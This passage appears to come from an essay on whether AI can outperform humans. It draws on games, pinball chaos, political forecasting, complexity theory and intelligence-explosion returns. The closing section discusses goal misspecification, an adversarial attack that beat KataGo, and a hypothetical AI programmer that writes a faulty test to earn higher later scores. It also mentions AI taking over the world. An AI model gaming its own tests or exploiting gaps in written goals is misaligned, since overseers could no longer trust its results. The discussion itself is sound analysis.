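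The objection leaves open whether AI systems will outperform people. To do so, they need only an advantage over people, and nobody has to know how far they are from the optimum. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that to take over the world, robots would need only better rules of thumb than the ones people got from evolution, not efficient solutions to every hard problem. In the Hex calculation, too, a program could fall further behind perfect play every year while keeping a 1,000-point lead over a competitor.

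Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If no games were drawn, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. A smaller edge takes more games to add up. A player who wins 55% of games wins a best-of-five match 59% of the time and a best-of-101 match 84% of the time.

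Outside games, this reasoning also assumes that the contest repeats and its results accumulate, whereas many important decisions happen only once. It assumes, too, that the two sides start with similar resources. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo twice after receiving two extra stones, and outside games people may hold much larger advantages. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) mentions money, allies, social standing and the trust of others. AI systems may acquire these too, but skill alone doesn't guarantee it.

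### How much headroom is left

If the world meets the requirements for a big world simulator, more capacity is always worth having. Several writers disagree, arguing that many tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. Both views can be right about the same task. For example, a weather forecaster may be very close to the best forecast anyone can make while still being very far from knowing next month's weather.

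Grace describes several kinds of task with little headroom. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, forks may be 95% as good as they can ever be, and improvement in tasks like long-range weather forecasting quickly becomes infeasible. She expects a lot of headroom where thinking speed is the bottleneck, or where people use clumsy methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators. Contests are unusual because a brilliant AI prosecutor would beat a human defence lawyer, but if both sides use AI, everything may be as it was before. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she doesn't consider this obvious.

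#### Pinball

Jeffrey Heninger works out an example of a low ceiling in AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). A ball moves without friction between three disks, and the player tries to keep it bouncing among them for as long as possible. The disks have radius $R = 2$ cm and stand $L = 5$ cm apart.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance $\Delta$. The ball then hits the disk where the surface has a slightly different slope, which changes the angle of impact by at least $\Delta/R$. The reflection doubles this difference, and by the time the ball reaches the next disk, its path is off by at least $2L\Delta/R$, or five times the original error. After $n$ bounces, the error is at least

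$$\Delta_n = 5^n\,\Delta_0.$$

An initial error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Quantum mechanics rules out a much better aim, so no player, however intelligent, can plan further ahead than this. A player who aims to within a tenth of a millimetre loses control after about three bounces, and aiming a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine bounces to that.

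The calculation is sound, but Heninger notes that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers and shoot it up ramps that score points and return it, so they mostly avoid the chaotic part of the board. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a commenter replied that control usually works this way. The limit on how well someone can play is low if the goal is to keep the ball among the disks, but much higher if the goal is to score points.

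*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos. A double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from another, normally swings unpredictably, but rapid vibration holds it upright. The essay also objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, since it could have been used to show that humans can't plan either. The important unknown is how much of the world's predictable structure people have yet to find.

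Heninger and Johnson (2023) make a narrower claim in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* than some of their critics assume. They accept that many tasks leave much room for improvement, and that the averages of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its details aren't. They also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate. To establish a general limit on AI, one would also need to show that important goals usually depend on something unpredictable that no plan can avoid.

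#### Long-term plans

Barak and Edelman apply a similar idea to leadership:

1. The further ahead a plan reaches, the less anyone can predict its effects.
2. Beyond some point, the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule.
3. Leaders of companies and countries have to make decisions whose effects lie beyond that point.
4. AI will therefore have a much larger advantage over people in engineering than in leadership.

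As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite scores from Swedish army entrance exams. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. Yet the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

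This is weak evidence about AI. The scores show who becomes a chief executive, not how much better a company would do under someone far more capable. They also cover a narrow range, since the gap between the most gifted people and the average is small compared with the gap between people and chess programs. One reader disputed the contrast between occupations, pointing out that mathematicians also pursue long-term programmes. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof.

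Chess can't settle this dispute. The 517-move win in the seven-piece tables is longer than any person can follow, but it works because nothing random happens along the way. Poker is closer to the case Barak and Edelman have in mind. The best program of 2007 lost to Cepheus by 0.027 big blinds per hand, while luck changes the result of a hand by about 5 big blinds. The difference in skill would take about 92,000 hands to distinguish from luck. Chance therefore makes an advantage hard to detect but doesn't remove it. A leader who makes thousands of similar decisions could benefit from it, but one who makes a few very important decisions might never notice it.

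#### Speed and irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor think that games give a misleading picture of superintelligence:

1. Machines far outplay people at chess because people calculate slowly.
2. In most real tasks, speed matters much less.
3. In many of them, including political forecasting, most errors come from chance, and people are already close to the limit.
4. AI will therefore not do much better at such tasks than trained people, especially if those people have tools of their own.

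The record of games suggests that the first premise is not a full explanation. Shin had five hours per game and KataGo only 20 seconds per move, yet Shin needed a two-stone handicap. A computer calculates a great deal in 20 seconds, but the amount of calculation doesn't fully explain playing strength, since AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions. Leela's raw policy, without any search, chose correctly in all but one of 430 four-piece endgame positions. These programs also judge positions well, and more time doesn't automatically improve people's judgment.

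*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by oliviahelens, names two tasks in which people turned out to be far from the limit. The accuracy of protein structure predictions had levelled off at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for years, and not for lack of time. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. A reader of the group's blog paraphrases one of its arguments as saying that people keep hailing some genius as the limit of human potential until a greater one comes along. This is a good reason to distrust supposed limits, but some limits are real. Nobody will ever beat a perfect chess endgame table, and OpenAI's computer-checked proof of November 2026 rules out any method of matrix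 multiplication with an exponent below 9/4.

Chess also shows what can happen to people who work with machines. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, teams of a human and a program beat programs playing alone. According to oliviahelens, the human had become useless by about 2013, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the human can now hardly do better than defer to the program. A team can always match its program if the human accepts every move, but then the human no longer decides anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people will remain in control therefore depends on there being tasks where human judgement still adds something.

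#### Political forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters. On questions from prediction markets, one system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time. However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* (2026), objects that today's systems also answer completely different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered. Even if the result is correct, a tie doesn't refute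 the prediction, which would fail only if AI moved clearly ahead.

For persuasion, oliviahelens cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 tailored its arguments to the individual and was usually more persuasive in debates than human opponents. This doesn't test the prediction either, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate.

Scott Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will move well ahead of people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), he responds to Daniel Reeves, who thinks people may already be near the limit. A 2010 study Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football and 6% for film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched. On political questions, good forecasters improve on always forecasting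 50% by 0.13 points of Brier score, compared with 0.04 in the sports data.

Alexander then makes three rough estimates of how good a forecaster could become, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. The last column shows the average probability such a forecaster would give to events that later happen, when the prediction market probability is 50%.

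| Assumed improvement over the best people | Score | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| As large as that of prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| As large as that of Samotsvety, a leading team, over other superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| As large as that of the best possible chess player over top humans | 85 | 62% |

The table's last row comes from handicap games. In the years after Deep Blue, a one-pawn handicap was enough for the best humans to beat programs, but programs can now give them a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns, or about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then assumes that the best forecasters are equally far from their own limit. The handicap shows that top players are at least that far from perfect play, but it doesn't measure how predictable politics is, so the last row is only an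 analogy with chess.

### Complexity and the returns to intelligence

Another argument for a ceiling starts from the theory of computational complexity. Gwern reconstructs it from essays by the writer Ramez Naam and others, roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that require intelligence belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Computers can solve such tasks only when they are small, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
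3. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards, and these remain small in the long run.
4. The effects of highly capable AI will therefore be small.

Gwern rejects each premise. Hardness proofs usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but a good approximation is often enough. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so one agent can be a million times faster than another even if difficulty grows at the same rate for both. Small differences in performance can decide a contest. And once one AI system works, its owner can run many copies.

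Chess and Go directly support the reply to the second premise. Their generalised versions are EXPTIME-complete, yet programs beat every human at chess and Go, so complexity is a poor guide to who will win. It is a better guide to how much computation is needed to prove the value of a position, which is still enormous.

Approximation doesn't always work as well as it does for routes. In Nim, AlphaZero-style programs struggled as the number of heaps grew, because a nearly correct parity calculation is useless. A commenter discussing *Complexity No Bar to AI* defends complexity as a reasonable rule of thumb, especially when one considers how hard it is to find approximate answers in typical cases. That standard would require examining each task separately, and Gwern also concludes that establishing a limit on AI would require such a detailed analysis.

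#### When intelligence improves itself

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what happens when an AI system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. According to MIRI's announcement of the report (2013), people approach this question with evidence such as human evolution, the growth of computing power and the long improvement of chess programs. Yudkowsky proposes that each side of the debate write down a curve for the return on investing intelligence in this way, so that everyone can see which past observations would contradict it.

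A simple model shows why the curve matters. Suppose one unit of improvement lets the system find $k$ further units, each of which again leads to $k$ more. The total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots$$

The total is 2 if $k$ is 0.5 and 10 if $k$ is 0.9. If $k$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit until something outside the model stops it. A modest difference in returns can therefore make an enormous difference to the total gain.

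Games provide only part of what we need to estimate $k$. They show how much skill a program gains from more computation, but winning at chess doesn't help a program design faster chips or a better chess program. In AI research, improved systems do help produce the next ones. For example, according to oliviahelens, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. This share doesn't determine $k$, because writing code may not be what holds research back. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI development has long relied on AI, and they expect it to become gradually more automated.

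Even in games, whether returns to computation diminish depends on the unit. Tenfold more training computation adds a roughly constant number of Elo points, which looks like diminishing returns. But a lead of $d$ points also means that the stronger player's expected score is $10^{d/400}$ times the weaker player's. Ten times the computation gives a lead of 510 points in Hex, a ratio of about 19 to 1, and 220 points in Connect Four, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. Measured by this ratio, returns increase in Hex and diminish in Connect Four, until both games reach their ceiling. Claims of diminishing or accelerating returns are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which unit matters for the task.

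### Playing perfectly for the wrong goal

Even if an AI system came close to optimal behaviour in an open environment, its skill would show how well it pursued its goal, not whether its designers had chosen the right goal. For example, a program can play Othello perfectly when its goal is only to win, even though its designers wanted it to win by as many discs as possible.

In the first attack on KataGo, the attacker's wins were valid under the scoring rules as written, although any human would have considered its scattered stones dead. This difference between the written rules and ordinary practice had caused little trouble until researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo. The better a program optimizes, the more likely it is to find any gap between the written goal and the one people had in mind. Games therefore directly support the claim that such gaps matter more as skill increases,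 but they don't show how common or harmful the gaps are in other tasks.

Barak and Edelman are more optimistic, because they expect developers to train powerful systems on short tasks. They imagine an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, get a low score once and then get high scores on every later task. Barak and Edelman argue that it wouldn't, because its training rewarded each task separately. They compare it to GPT-3, an early language model whose training rewarded the prediction of one word at a time. Repeating a meaningless word would eventually make the text very easy to predict, but GPT-3 didn't make its first few predictions worse to make later ones easier.

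Their argument assumes that a trained system maximizes its training objective, an idealisation that the big world hypothesis calls into question. KataGo was trained to win, yet it passed when passing lost the game. A training objective is therefore an unreliable guide to behaviour in unusual situations, whether the conclusion is that a system is safe or that it is dangerous.

An AI system can do serious harm even if it doesn't maximize anything and accepts any plan that achieves its goal. A chess player that uses a table of results can choose moves this way, and losing a piece needlessly on the way to a win does no harm. In an open environment, however, a plan's side effects can matter more than the goal. Suppose that 3% of the plans that would complete a task also do serious harm, and that the system picks among the successful plans at random. Over 100 such tasks, the chance of at least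 one harmful choice is about 95%. Designers could add a rule for choosing among successful plans, but that rule would be a further goal that they would also have to get right.

Imperfect play also matters for safety. A system that is far from optimal may have weaknesses that much less capable opponents can exploit, as human players did with KataGo. People might use such a weakness to stop a dangerous system or to make a useful one misbehave. Researchers found KataGo's weaknesses by training against fixed copies of it. AI developers can likewise run as many copies of their own systems as they can afford, which gives them a cheap, exact simulator of the system, though not of the world in which it will act. But even the versions of KataGo that researchers had trained to resist the attack lost to new attackers, so finding a weakness this way does not show that no others remain.
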